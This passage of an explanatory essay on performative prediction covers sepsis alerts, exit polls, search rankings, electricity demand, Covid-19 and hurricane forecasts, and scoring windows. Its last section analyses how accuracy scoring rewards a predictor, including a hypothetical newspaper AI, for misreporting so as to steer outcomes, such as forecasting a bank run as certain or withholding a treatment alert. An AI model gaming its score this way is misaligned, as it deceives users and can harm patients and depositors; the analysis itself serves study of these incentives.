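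A model's accuracy can also decline because a hospital changed its laboratory tests or began admitting different patients, so a decline is not evidence that the alert succeeded. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the alert. Escobar did this with hospitals still waiting for the system, and Gallo and colleagues did it with patients just below the threshold.

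### When a model learns from the people it is supposed to warn

A forecast's measured accuracy can also overstate its usefulness when the people it is meant to help have already begun to respond. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use. The model updates its score every 20 minutes from each patient's electronic record. The data covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them.

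They graded the same model three times, counting fewer of its predictions each time:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

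The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a physician had already started treatment. An alert at that point would be accurate, but it would add little to what the physician already believed.

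Part of the decline occurs because less is known about a patient earlier in a stay, which makes any forecast harder. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first sign of suspicion. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. They concluded that both the shortage of early data and the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' behavior contributed.

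The study describes how people's actions affect the prediction, and doesn't show that alerts changed anyone's outcome. A short horizon can make the effect of those actions on the prediction a worse problem, because the closer a prediction is to the event, the more likely someone has already acted and left traces in the record. A developer who saw high accuracy an hour before onset might mistake it for useful warning.

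The formal time of onset may also be the wrong deadline. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers asked 153 clinicians at three medical centers to read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that warned them 4 hours before the patient met that definition would be about 3 hours late. The real gap may be smaller, because reading prepared cases is easier than watching a busy ward. But a horizon measured to the predicted event can overstate how much time people have to use the forecast.

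### How a model can harm patients and stay accurate

Clinicians sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, rather than try to prevent the predicted outcome, because treatment is scarce or because they expect it to be futile. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death. A high predicted risk may lead a medical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Nobody can observe whether the patient would have survived if the team had continued treatment.

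Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through a hypothetical case involving radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical center wants to give it to fewer patients. With invented survival figures added, the case runs as follows:

1. At first, everyone receives radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months. Of 100 with fast-growing tumors, 40 do.
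2. Researchers build a model from these records. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner.
3. The center decides to reserve radiotherapy for patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is at least 50 percent. Patients with fast-growing tumors no longer receive it.
4. Fast-growing tumors, however, respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, only 25 of those 100 patients survive. The patients with slow-growing tumors still receive it, although it does nothing for their survival, and 60 of them survive as before.
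5. The gap between the groups has widened from 20 to 35 percentage points, so the model now ranks patients better. Its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while 15 more people have died.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for the patients with fast-growing tumors and only 25 percent survived. But if a team treated this as an ordinary error and retrained the model on the new records, the problem would become harder to see. The new model would predict 25 percent, the center would keep withholding treatment, and 25 percent would survive. The prediction would then be a fixed point and pass every later test of accuracy, and the records would contain no recent patients with fast-growing tumors who had received radiotherapy.

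Whether a rise in AUROC is good or bad news depends on whom clinicians treated before the model arrived and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the combinations for their simple setting:

| Whom the new rule treats | Whom clinicians treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
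| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The successful ward alert belongs in the top row, where accuracy falls because treatment works, and the radiotherapy case belongs in the bottom row. A hospital that knew only whether its AUROC had risen or fallen could not tell which of the two cases it was seeing.

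These results come from mathematics and simulations, not observations of patients. The simulations suggest that the harmful case doesn't need unusual conditions. It appeared with moderate treatment effects and even when the treatment worked about equally well for everyone, and in some runs the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. This happens because, if a treatment helps everybody but only patients with a good outlook continue to receive it, the gap between their outcomes and those of other patients widens.

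Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to a similar real practice in small-cell lung cancer, where clinicians use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly. Whether those scores have harmed anyone depends on how much the withheld treatment would have helped. To answer such questions, they recommend trials that give only some clinicians access to a model and compare how the two groups' patients do, since monitoring the model's accuracy alone would not be enough.

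### Voters, web searches and electricity bills

Researchers rarely have such complete records outside hospitals, but a change in French election law allowed them to measure how voters respond to predictions. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had made the likely winner public. A reform then moved their vote earlier, so people no longer knew the result when they voted. By comparing elections before and after the reform, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, estimated that knowing the likely winner lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

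The voters had at most a few hours to respond to the news before voting ended. Within the territories, the shift toward the expected winner was self-fulfilling. Nationally it made almost no difference, because mainland voters had already cast their ballots and the territories are small. The large fall in turnout didn't directly affect what the polls predicted, which was who would win. The reform also changed the day of the vote, so the estimate assumes that the new day did not itself raise turnout.

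Search engines act on predictions much faster. They place results they expect to be relevant near the top, and people tend to click on what they see first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, built a browser extension that quietly rearranged search results at random for volunteers. Because the order was random, any difference in clicks came from a result's position, not its quality. Over tens of thousands of clicks, results the extension moved down received substantially fewer.

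People responded within seconds, and their response was self-fulfilling because a high position attracts the clicks that appear to justify it. But the experiment measured clicks, not whether people found what they wanted. The volunteers had also chosen to install the extension, so they may not have been typical users.

Forecasts of peak electricity demand can be self-defeating, because companies respond to them by using less power. In Texas, large industrial customers pay transmission charges based on how much power they use when demand peaks in each of the four summer months. Nobody knows in advance when the peak will come, so companies use forecasts to decide when to cut back. *The Response of Large Industrial Energy Consumers to Four Coincident Peak (4CP) Transmission Charges* (Zarnikau and Thal, 2013) found that the largest users reduced their consumption by up to 4 percent in these periods.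 The reductions usually lasted two to three hours, because companies couldn't be sure which interval would count.

A modest cut in demand can make a forecast of the peak wrong. Suppose demand would have reached 80,000 megawatts at 5:00 p.m. and 79,900 at 5:30. If companies expect the peak at 5:00 and cut 200 megawatts only then, the peak moves to 5:30. If they keep the cut going for three hours, both figures fall by 200 and the peak stays at 5:00, so the forecast is right about the time but slightly wrong about the amount. Zarnikau and Thal measured how much companies cut back, which doesn't by itself show how often the peak moved.

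The example also shows why the size of a response is a poor guide to its influence. A reduction of 200 megawatts is 0.25% of demand, but it determines which interval has the peak because demand in the two intervals was almost equal. Likewise, a small bandwagon effect could change who wins a close election but not a landslide.

Drivers can respond to a route estimate within minutes, but the traffic results described earlier come from mathematical models of drivers' behavior. They don't measure how much published estimates have changed travel times on real roads.

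### Do faster responses have larger effects?

The measured cases differ in how far ahead people were looking, how quickly they responded and what the researchers counted:

| Case | Time between forecast and outcome | Speed of response | Measured change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser ward alert (Escobar) | 12 hours | Not measured | Deaths within 30 days 16% lower; intensive care admissions 9% lower | Self-defeating |
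| Stanford ward alert (Gallo and colleagues) | 6 to 18 hours | Not measured | Emergencies 10.4 percentage points lower near the threshold | Self-defeating |
| TREWS sepsis alert (Adams and colleagues) | Varied | Confirmation within 3 hours | Hospital deaths 3.3 points lower than with slower or no confirmation | Unclear, since all these patients had sepsis |
| Exit polls (Morton and colleagues) | Hours | Hours | Turnout about 11 points lower; more votes for the expected winner | Self-fulfilling locally |
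| Search ranking (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues) | Seconds | Seconds | Fewer clicks on results moved down | Self-fulfilling |
| Peak electricity demand (Zarnikau and Thal) | Hours | Cuts lasting 2 to 3 hours | Use by large customers up to 4% lower | Self-defeating |

People's responses can clearly change a predicted outcome within a day, and sometimes within seconds. Whether they make the prediction more or less accurate depends mostly on what people want. Clinicians want to prevent emergencies and companies want to avoid using power at peak demand, so their responses make the forecast less likely to come true. People choosing a search result have no wish to prove the ranking wrong, and many treat it as advice, which tends to confirm it.

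The cases do not show that shorter response delays go with larger effects. A percentage of deaths can't be compared with a percentage of clicks or megawatts, and the two ward studies, which measured outcomes most carefully, did not measure the delay. A fair test would vary the speed of response in one setting while keeping the forecast the same. The TREWS study comes closest to this. It found better outcomes when clinicians confirmed alerts sooner, but it did not randomize response speed.

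How strongly a prediction influences its outcome probably depends less on how quickly people respond than on whether they can take an effective action. Clicking on a different link takes little effort. Treating a deteriorating patient requires staff, a correct diagnosis and a treatment that works, so clinicians may respond to an alert immediately without changing the outcome. In the Thai trial, clinicians gave some patients antibiotics sooner, but this alone doesn't show how many of them recovered because of it.

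These cases also can't show how common such influence is, because researchers chose most of them after someone had noticed that a forecast might be changing its outcome or had introduced the forecast for that purpose. The review by Yin and colleagues is less selective, since it included every eligible trial of hospital surveillance whether or not the system had worked. The average effect in that review was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Estimating how often short-range forecasts change their outcomes would require a random sample of the forecasts people use and a measurement of what happens when some people don't receive them.

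## When is a prediction useful before it can influence its outcome?

The argument against short scoring windows applies to people who want to change the outcome they ask about. A hospital that expects more Covid-19 patients next week may only want enough beds for them. It can open a ward within a few days, while measures that reduce patient numbers, such as closing restaurants, take longer to affect the figures. A forecast a few days ahead could help the hospital and still be scored fairly, because the result would be known before anyone's response had changed it much.

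A prediction that is useful before it can influence its outcome is the main counterexample to the argument. This can happen only if people can prepare for the outcome faster than their combined response to the prediction can change it.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, while a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

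Let *a* be the action, *Y* the outcome and *u*(*a*, *Y*) the payoff. The effect of doing slightly more of the action is then

d*u*/d*a* = ∂*u*/∂*a* + (∂*u*/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*a*).

The term ∂*u*/∂*a* is the direct benefit of the action if the outcome stays the same. The rest of the benefit comes from changing the outcome. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂*Y*/∂*a* is zero and only the direct benefit remains. That benefit depends on whether it rains, which is why a forecast helps. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so it is worth doing only if it changes the weather. Using a forecast for protection relies on the direct benefit, while using it for prevention relies on changing the outcome.

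Many decisions involve both protection and prevention. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of forecasting how long a worker will be unemployed, which could help her decide how much to save and how to look for a job. Saving more is mainly protective, while searching harder is preventive because it may end her unemployment sooner and make the forecast wrong. They also give the example of identifying the young people at highest risk so that social programs can help them. This use is more preventive than protective, since the help is meant to change what happens to them.

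Coping with a predicted outcome can also change it if enough people do so at once. The depositors in Merton's parable withdrew their money to protect their savings, and their combined withdrawals destroyed the bank. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam can also create another one. Whether a use of a prediction is protective therefore depends on the combined effect of everyone's responses as well as each person's intent.

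Kleinberg and colleagues' main example shows another way to keep a decision from affecting a forecast's grade. They studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for someone who will die within the year. The researchers used insurance records from before the operation to predict who would die between 1 and 12 months after it. About 4 percent of all patients died in that period, compared with 24 percent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving those operations to lower-risk patients instead avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year but delayed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived.

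The scoring window excludes deaths in the first month after surgery because the surgery itself may have caused some of them. If a surgeon cancelled an operation because of a forecast, the patient would no longer face that danger, and the forecast would have influenced its outcome. Opening the window after the first month avoids most of this influence, as a short window does by closing before most of it arrives. The late opening works only if surgery has little effect on survival after the first month. It would not work for an epidemic, where the effect of people's responses grows over time.

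### Ten weeks of Covid-19 forecasts

In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) collected forecasts from 13 teams from October 12 to December 19, 2020, as the second wave reached both countries. Every week, the teams forecast confirmed cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Most teams gave a range of possible numbers with probabilities attached. The organizers published their grading rules before the study began.

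Bracher and colleagues concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because they expected new public health measures to have less effect on the numbers over those periods. Teams submitted their forecasts early in the week, and each forecast week ended on a Saturday, so the two horizons were actually 5 and 12 days. Someone who catches the virus today must develop symptoms, take a test and get a result before appearing in the official count, so a lockdown that begins tomorrow would hardly change the number of cases reported in 5 days.

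The four-week horizon came from forecasts of deaths, which lag further behind infections than cases do. The organizers extended it to cases during the summer of 2020, when there were few infections and the rules rarely changed. In the fall, governments changed the rules more often, and the organizers concluded that case forecasts more than 12 days ahead depended too heavily on measures nobody knew about yet. They kept collecting the longer forecasts but removed them from the main view of their website. Most of the models assumed that current measures would continue, so their longer forecasts described what would happen if governments did nothing new.

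Bracher and colleagues wanted to exclude the effects of new measures, whatever had prompted them, and did not test whether any government acted because of a forecast. But a window too short for new measures to change the count is also too short for measures prompted by a forecast to change it. Forecasts could have prompted measures in Germany, where lawmakers used the number of new cases over seven days as the main criterion for tightening or relaxing restrictions. A forecast of cases was therefore also a forecast of that number, and an official who believed it might have acted before the actual count was available.

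The researchers judged the forecasts against a simple rule that each week's number would equal the last known one. The table gives the average error for each week's count. The combined forecast is the median of the teams' forecasts.

| Weekly count | Combined forecast, 5 days ahead | No-change rule, 5 days ahead | Combined forecast, 12 days ahead | No-change rule, 12 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
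| Cases, Germany | 11,534 | 18,475 | 37,620 | 32,690 |
| Cases, Poland | 14,196 | 28,164 | 39,829 | 52,890 |
| Deaths, Germany | 200 | 479 | 334 | 835 |
| Deaths, Poland | 215 | 437 | 471 | 834 |

The combined forecast's error for cases roughly tripled between 5 and 12 days ahead. In Germany, its error at 12 days was larger than the no-change rule's, although the two were about equal on a score that also took the forecast ranges into account. The forecasts' ranges were also too narrow. The combined forecast's 95 percent range for cases 12 days ahead contained the actual number in only 7 of 9 weeks in Germany and 6 of 9 in Poland. Further ahead, almost no team did meaningfully better than the no-change rule on cases, but the combined forecast and several teams still beat it on deaths at three or even four weeks.

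Part of the difficulty in Germany was that the response arrived within the window. Most models expected cases to keep rising in early November, but the numbers leveled off, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. The no-change rule always predicts a plateau, so it did well. Forecasts based on human judgment also adapted quickly, perhaps because people could take account of a new measure before it affected the data. (Two of the models that ignored such measures adapted quickly too, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

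### What could a hospital do with 5 or 12 days' notice?

Bracher and colleagues mention allocating resources as one use of such forecasts, but they did not study what hospitals did with them. With 5 days' notice, a hospital could plausibly postpone planned operations, call in extra staff and convert a ward. With 12 days, it might also hire temporary nurses or arrange to send patients elsewhere. These preparations would not change how many people had caught the virus, but they might save some of them, so they could influence the outcome if the forecast were of deaths rather than cases.

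The forecasts in the study were not well suited to these decisions. They covered cases and deaths, while a hospital needs to know about admissions, and only three of the models produced forecasts below the national level. The organizers considered adding hospital admissions but gave them lower priority, partly because they were unsure what data would be available. A hospital would gain most from the longer notice, but at 12 days the combined forecast of German cases was no better than assuming no change. The study gives good evidence that a 5-day forecast of cases is fairly safe to grade, but weaker evidence that hospitals could have used it.

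Even the case for safety is incomplete, because some decisions change the number of recorded cases without changing the number of infections. In early September, Poland required people to have four symptoms at once to get a test. In late October, it reduced the requirement to one. Germany's public health institute warned in November that the latest week's cases were not fully comparable with earlier ones. On November 24, the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to their records. Only two teams, both based in Poland, adjusted their forecasts for this.

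An infection takes days to appear in the official figures, but a new testing rule can change those figures almost immediately. If a forecast of a sharp rise persuaded a health ministry to test more people, the extra tests would find more cases and make the forecast look right, even if the number of infections had not changed. The response delay that matters for a scoring window is therefore the time a forecast takes to affect the recorded result in the fastest way possible, which for Covid-19 cases can be through a change in testing.

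Counting cases by the day symptoms began would have followed the disease more closely, though the count would still have depended on who could get a test. But the German authorities knew that date for only 50 to 70 percent of cases, and Poland did not publish it. Bracher and colleagues used the date on which cases reached the national authorities, partly because later corrections to those figures were usually small. This made the forecasts easier to score but made the scores more sensitive to changes in reporting.

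### Predicting a hurricane and predicting its effects

Hurricane forecasters do not need a short scoring window, because no response to a forecast can change where a storm goes. They can publish a forecast a week ahead and then compare it with the storm's actual path.

Hurricane forecasts have improved quickly. A Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as good on average as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The company released the model for anyone to use (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). By early September 2026, the model was predicting storm tracks in both the Atlantic and the Pacific more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center, according to the meteorologist Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

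In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) describes how conventional models first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start. Lowry found in a follow-up, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, that other AI models vary in quality. The Hurricane Center's specialists still blend several models, because a single model's predicted track can change sharply from one run to the next.

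An extra day of warning is valuable because deaths and damage depend on how people respond. Suppose one system predicts where a storm will come ashore, and another predicts that it will kill 50 people in a particular county. Officials believe both forecasts and order an evacuation, and 5 people die. The evacuation doesn't affect the accuracy of the landfall forecast, but the forecast of deaths is wrong by 45, although it may have helped save those 45 people. A forecast of traffic on the evacuation routes would have the same problem as the navigation app after the concert.

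Leaving the county is protective use of the forecast of the storm, and preventive use of the forecast of deaths. As track forecasts improve and give people more time to leave, they may have more influence on deaths, but they will still have none on the track. (The comparisons from 2026 measured how well the models predicted storms. They do not show how many people left earlier or survived because of the better forecasts.)

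The choice of what to predict can therefore matter as much as the length of the scoring window. A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict between usefulness and safe grading by predicting something that comes before the harm and cannot be changed by people. The math test for college students described earlier works similarly.

Someone still has to work out what the prediction means for the outcome people care about. An emergency manager needs to know which streets will flood and which residents have no car. If she asks an AI system how many people the storm will strand, she is again asking about something her decisions will change. Some outcomes also have no earlier cause that would be a good substitute to predict. An election result consists of the choices of people who may have read the forecast. For a bank run, an auditor could report on the bank's assets, which may be useful, but the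 bank in Merton's parable failed despite a sound balance sheet.

### When people respond gradually

Rain and hurricane tracks do not respond to forecasts. Covid-19 cases do, but slowly, so how much a forecast affects them depends on timing. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the world settles into a new state at some point after a model comes into use, but gives little detail about when. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this may take hours for drivers following a navigation system and years for loan applicants learning how a bank's model works.

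Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to cover gradual responses. In one of their examples, the population in each round is a mixture of its previous state and its full response to the current model, so each round closes the same proportion of the gap between the two. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, used this rule in a simulation and worked out how much of the response has happened after any number of rounds.

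To apply the rule to a forecast, let each round be a day and let *d* be the share of the response that is still to come after one day. After two days, *d* × *d* is still to come, and after *w* days, *dʷ*. So

share of the eventual response that has arrived after *w* days = 1 − *dʷ*.

A small *d* means a fast response. The formula can describe both how people prepare for an outcome and how their behavior affects it, and *d* can differ between the two.

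In an invented example, a city forecasts how many new Covid-19 patients will arrive at its hospitals on a certain day, publishes the forecast, and grades it on that day, so the horizon and the scoring window are both *w* days. Hospitals prepare quickly, and each day leaves only 30 percent of the remaining work undone (*d* = 0.3). Residents who read the forecast start to avoid crowds, which lowers the number of new patients slowly, with each day leaving 90 percent of the remaining change still to come (*d* = 0.9).

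| Days from forecast to result | Share of protective benefit | Share of influence on the result | Share of preventive benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 99% | 34% | 34% |
| 7 | Almost 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 14 | Almost 100% | 77% | 77% |

With two days' notice, the hospitals have finished 91 percent of their preparations, while the number of patients has moved only 19 percent of the way to its new level. A two-day forecast gives the city about 9 percent less protective benefit than a 14-day forecast and has three-quarters less influence on the graded result. City officials who want fewer patients can't reduce that influence without losing the same share of the benefit because, like the staff using the ward alert, they benefit only through the forecast's influence. For them, benefit and influence are both at 19 percent after two days and 77 percent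 after 14.

These percentages do not show how large the influence is. A forecast that would eventually lower the number of new patients from 500 a day to 400 would have lowered the daily number by 19 after two days. If it would eventually lower the number only to 490, the difference after two days would be about 2, which the city could probably ignore.

The remaining 81 percent of the influence still occurs, but only after the city has graded the forecast.

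### When does a shorter window help?

Let *d*₁ be the time protective action takes and *d*₂ the time the prediction takes to influence the outcome. If *d*₁ is smaller than *d*₂, people prepare faster than the outcome responds, so shortening the window reduces the prediction's influence proportionally more than it reduces the protective benefit. If the two are equal, shortening the window reduces both by the same proportion.

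If *d*₁ is larger than *d*₂, a shorter window worsens the balance between protective benefit and influence. Suppose a forecast of a fuel shortage leads drivers to fill their tanks the same day, while hospitals need weeks to install fuel storage for their generators. With *d*₁ = 0.9 and *d*₂ = 0.3, a two-day window would allow 91 percent of the influence but only 19 percent of the protective benefit.

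Even when protective action is faster, the difference has to be large enough. Suppose the city wants at least 90 percent of the protective benefit and will accept at most 20 percent of the influence. The window then has to satisfy

ln(0.1) / ln(*d*₁) ≤ *w* ≤ ln(0.8) / ln(*d*₂).

With the figures in the table, the window must be between 1.9 and 2.1 days long, so two days is just acceptable. If the feedback were a little faster, with *d*₂ = 0.8, the upper limit would fall to one day and no window would meet both requirements. Officials using the forecast for prevention could never meet both requirements.

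The city would also need a forecast that is accurate enough at the chosen horizon. Forecast errors in the Covid-19 study grew quickly between 5 and 12 days, which suggests that a short horizon would make this easier.

The formula assumes that some feedback begins immediately, but reported cases usually respond after a delay because infections take time to be recorded. Suppose nothing changes for the first 5 days and the feedback then follows the same pattern as before. A forecast graded at 5 days, the shorter of the two main horizons in the Covid-19 study, would have no influence on its result, while hospitals would have finished more than 99 percent of their preparations. At 12 days, 52 percent of the influence would have taken effect. The delay therefore makes the 5-day horizon a much better choice than the basic formula suggests.

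A few fast responders can remove part of this advantage. Brown and colleagues also model a population split into equal groups that react one round apart, starting immediately, because some people get information sooner. The average delay can be long even though the influence starts at once. In the city example, suppose a tenth of the influence arrives immediately, perhaps through extra testing, and the rest begins after 5 days, as before. The share of influence that reaches the result then rises from zero to 10 percent at 5 days, and from 52 to 57 percent at 12 days. Someone choosing a short window therefore needs to know about the fastest responses as well as the average delay.

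### How could someone measure the two delays?

To check whether a window meets the condition, the city would have to measure how quickly hospitals prepare and how quickly the outcome changes. Hospital records would show when staff opened beds and changed shifts, but staff would have done some of this without the forecast. So the city could run a trial, sending the forecast to randomly chosen hospitals and comparing them with the others. If the hospitals that received it had opened 7 more beds than the others after one day, and eventually opened 10 more, then 30 percent of the response was still to come after the first day, and *d*₁ is 0.3.

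The feedback is harder to measure. Researchers would need to publish the forecast in only some cities and compare the number of patients day by day. If cities with the forecast had 19 fewer patients a day after two days and eventually had 100 fewer, 81 percent of the change was still to come after two days. Since *d*₂ × *d*₂ = 0.81, *d*₂ is 0.9. But people share news and travel between cities, which would make the forecast look less influential than it is. Withholding a useful forecast could also be unethical, in which case researchers might only be able to vary when each city received it.

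A short window depends most on influence in the first few days, which is also the hardest to detect. Ordinary daily variation could easily hide a difference of 19 patients. A trial that found no early influence might have been too small to detect it, so the city would need to know how large an effect the trial could have missed.

Researchers can get a rougher estimate without an experiment. In *Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared records of people's movements during the pandemic with the number of Covid-19 deaths. They shifted one series against the other, a step at a time, and chose the delay at which the two matched best. They then built forecasting models that first predicted people's behavior over that delay and used the result to predict deaths. These models' errors for Covid-19 were on average about 37 percent lower than those of the same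 models trained in the usual way. When the researchers applied the method to road traffic, errors were about 13 percent lower.

These gains suggest that the estimated delays contain useful information, but they do not show that one series caused changes in the other. A lockdown or a change of season could affect both, and the method always finds a best match, even between unrelated series. It also measures only the time between a change in behavior and a change in deaths, not the time people take to hear a forecast and act on it.

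Researchers may not have to wait for the whole response before estimating its speed. Izzo and colleagues' method compares recent rounds to estimate how the data change in response to a model, then projects where they will settle. In one simulation, the population needed 64 rounds to complete 99 percent of its response, but the method found a nearly optimal model within 50. The method assumes that researchers already know the general form of the data and that the response is smooth, and a real epidemic may not meet these assumptions. The result means a short record can reveal long-run influence, so closing the scoring window early does not by itself prevent a system from learning the later effects of its predictions.

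As with the ward alert, both delays can change after they are measured. Zhao and colleagues assume that the delay in past data will hold for new data, but faster testing, for example, would add new infections to the official count sooner.

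## Does scoring for accuracy reward steering the outcome?

If people respond to a forecast before scoring closes, the predictor can improve its score either by reporting a probability closer to the true one or by choosing a report that makes the outcome easier to predict. The report with the best expected score is usually a compromise between the two.

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a theater's Saturday show will sell out, and that this chance starts at 70 percent. Some readers who expect a full house hurry to buy tickets, so a higher forecast makes a sellout more likely. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyzed repeated forecasts of a yes-or-no event to which people respond in this proportional way. Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the true chance once people have responded. If the strength of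 the feedback is 0.3, then

*q* = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × *p*.

The new chance is a weighted average of the starting chance and the forecast. Each point added to the forecast raises the chance by 0.3 points. The only fixed point is a forecast of 70 percent, which leaves the chance at 70 percent.

### Accuracy and predictability

The website's expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*.

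Adding and subtracting *q*² splits this into the two terms that the weather forecaster faced earlier:

expected penalty = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The weather forecaster could reduce only the first, her error. The website can also reduce the second, the outcome's uncertainty, because its forecast changes *q*:

| Forecast | True chance after people respond | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected penalty |
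|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 75% | 71.5% | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 100% | 79.0% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 85 percent, although the true chance is then only 74.5 percent. Even a forecast that the show is certain to sell out would score as well as the honest forecast, despite being wrong about one time in five.

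The gain from exaggerating is small here, at 0.009 or about 4 percent of the penalty. A website that tried both reports would need about 6,000 forecasts of each kind to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. But a predictor with an accurate model of how readers respond could calculate the best report without any trials.

The distortion grows faster than the feedback. With feedback of 0.1, the best report is 72.5 percent, and with 0.2 it is about 77 percent. Once the feedback reaches 0.375, the best report is 100 percent, though the true chance is 81 percent.

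### Why the honest forecast is rarely the best one

Raising the forecast from 70 to 71 percent moves the true chance to 70.3 percent. The forecast is now 0.7 points too high, but because the penalty squares the error, this adds only 0.00005. The uncertainty term falls by 0.0012, about 25 times as much. The predictor should keep exaggerating until one more step would raise the error penalty as much as it lowers the uncertainty term.

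Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this problem is not limited to the Brier score or to proportional responses. They allow any response function, which gives the probability the predictor would believe after making each possible report, and they treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals that probability. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when predictions have no influence. They proved that for every such rule, some response function has exactly one honest report, and that report does not get the best score. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the theater example.

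They also proved that such cases are typical. Under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best report is also a fixed point is zero for a randomly drawn smooth response function, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. For a yes-or-no question, an honest report can be best only if a slightly different report would not change the outcome's probability, or if the predictor would get the same score whether or not the event happened. Under the Brier score, the second condition holds only for a report of 50 percent.

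In the bank run example from the first section, an honest newspaper AI would expect a penalty of 0.09 whether it forecast a 10 or a 90 percent chance of a run. If it does not have to be honest, its best report under the same response function is that a run is certain. The true chance of a run is then 94.6 percent, and the expected penalty is 0.054. The best reassuring report is about 3 percent, with an expected penalty of 0.078. The AI therefore gets its best score by making a run very likely, though a slightly different response function could have made the reassuring report score better.

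### Steering can help or harm the people who use the forecast

The Brier score's uncertainty term is largest when an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, so the score rewards a predictor for pushing that chance toward 0 or 100 percent. Whether this is good for users depends on which way they want the chance to move.

In the ward example, treatment lowers a patient's risk from 20 to 12 percent, and staff treat anyone with a forecast risk of 15 percent or more. No forecast can match the risk that results from it, but a forecast of 15 percent has an expected penalty of about 0.11, compared with at least 0.16 for any lower forecast. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by triggering treatment, which is also best for the patient.

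Now suppose some very sick patients have a 90 percent risk without treatment and 60 percent with it, and that staff treat when the forecast is 80 percent or more. A forecast of 80 percent leads to treatment and an expected penalty of 0.28. A forecast of 79 percent leads to no treatment and an expected penalty of 0.10. The predictor would score better by staying just under the threshold, and 30 more of every 100 such patients would deteriorate. Treatment helps these patients more than the first group, but it makes their outcomes harder to predict.

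The direction of the misreport also depends on how people respond to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two kinds of response. In the first, the true chance drifts toward the forecast, as in the theater example, and the report that scores best is more extreme than the truth. In the second, a confident forecast pulls the chance back toward 50 percent, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks certain. The report that scores best is then less extreme than the truth, because a modest forecast keeps the result more predictable. A user who doesn't know which response is occurring can't correct the forecast by always adjusting it in the same direction.

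### How wrong can the best report be?

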